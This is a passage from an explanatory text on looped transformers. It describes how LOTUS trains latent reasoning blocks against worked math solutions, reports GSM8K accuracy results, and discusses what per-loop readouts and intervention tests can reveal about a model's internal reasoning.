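Text doesn't usually include intermediate answers, but worked solutions to mathematics problems do. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, use these solutions as targets for a looped model called LOTUS. These targets are the closest equivalent in language models to the step-specific targets with which networks learned to follow links.

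Suppose the question is how many pens Ann has left if she buys three boxes of four and gives away five. The written solution is "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". LOTUS adds six blocks of 25 blank positions after the question and loops over them six times. After the last loop, the training loss compares the readout at the first block with "3 × 4 = 12" and the readout at the second with "12 − 5 = 7". The model then writes its final answer from the hidden states in the blocks, and a second loss grades that answer:

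L = ℓ(final answer) + λ·ℓ(reasoning steps)

In normal use, the model writes only the final answer, so it doesn't produce the reasoning one token at a time. This made the reasoning phase 2.5 times faster than writing out short mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster than writing full sentences.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for models based on Llama 3.2 3B. All the looped versions are also trained with a loss on the final answer.

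| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, no loops or reasoning | 38.3% |
| Loops, loss on the final answer only | 63.3% |
| Loops, reasoning steps graded during the loops | 68.2% |
| Loops, reasoning steps graded after the last loop | 70.0% |
| Write out the reasoning | 71.5% |

Grading the reasoning steps added almost seven points over grading only the answer. The extra positions and loops added about 25 points without any intermediate targets.

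LOTUS assigns its targets to positions and applies them all after the last loop, much like the state-machine experiments that graded every position at the exit. The version that graded steps during the loops, apparently one reasoning step per loop, did slightly worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that waiting lets the model keep refining the early blocks. The best timing seems to depend on the readout, though, because grading during the loops worked better (69.9% compared with 68.4%) when they sent the targets through an extra decoder instead of the model's own readout.

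The number of training loops mattered far more. A model trained with only two loops scored 14.6%, well below the 38.3% for answering directly. A model trained with six loops but stopped after two scored 40.0%, so a lack of computation alone doesn't explain the two-loop model's low score. Although its targets came from correct solutions, its loss required the whole chain of reasoning after two loops, probably before the model could work it out, and the answer then depended on poor intermediate states.

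LOTUS also needs a written step-by-step solution for every training problem, and most text has no such steps to copy. Fan and colleagues used about 385,000 solutions, and six blocks cover the solutions to about 99% of their problems.

### What a readout at each loop can show

A model can compute useful information in an early loop even if the readout there is poor. In Sharma and Vu's raw 129M models trained on the last loop alone, the cross-entropy after three loops was above 13.8, worse than the score of about 9.9 from giving every word in the vocabulary an equal chance. One more loop brought the loss down to 1.55, so the state after loop 3 must already have held much of what the prediction needed, in a form the readout couldn't decode.

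Agreement between loops is also weak evidence about how a model reasons. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's internal reasoning matches its final output more closely than written reasoning does. But the per-loop loss trains every loop to predict the same next word, so it would push their predictions towards agreement even if the later loops did little.

A rule that stops when the hidden state settles could also stop at a bad answer. In Kolokolov's models trained with exactly two passes, the direction of the state changed less and less with each extra pass, while the predictions got steadily worse. The state was settling in a region that the readout had never learned to handle.

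LOTUS has the most readable hidden states of these models. The readout's top choice is correct for 70.9% of the tokens in the written solutions. The readout was trained to do this, so the figure mainly shows that the training worked. Fan and colleagues also found that the readout gave numbers from other valid solutions more probability than random numbers, which suggests that the states contain more than a copy of one solution.

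That still doesn't show whether the model uses those numbers to reach its answer. The steering tests on Ouro and the state swaps in simulated machines addressed this by changing the hidden state and observing the effect. An equivalent test for LOTUS would replace the state holding "3 × 4 = 12" with one holding "3 × 6 = 18" and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 13.
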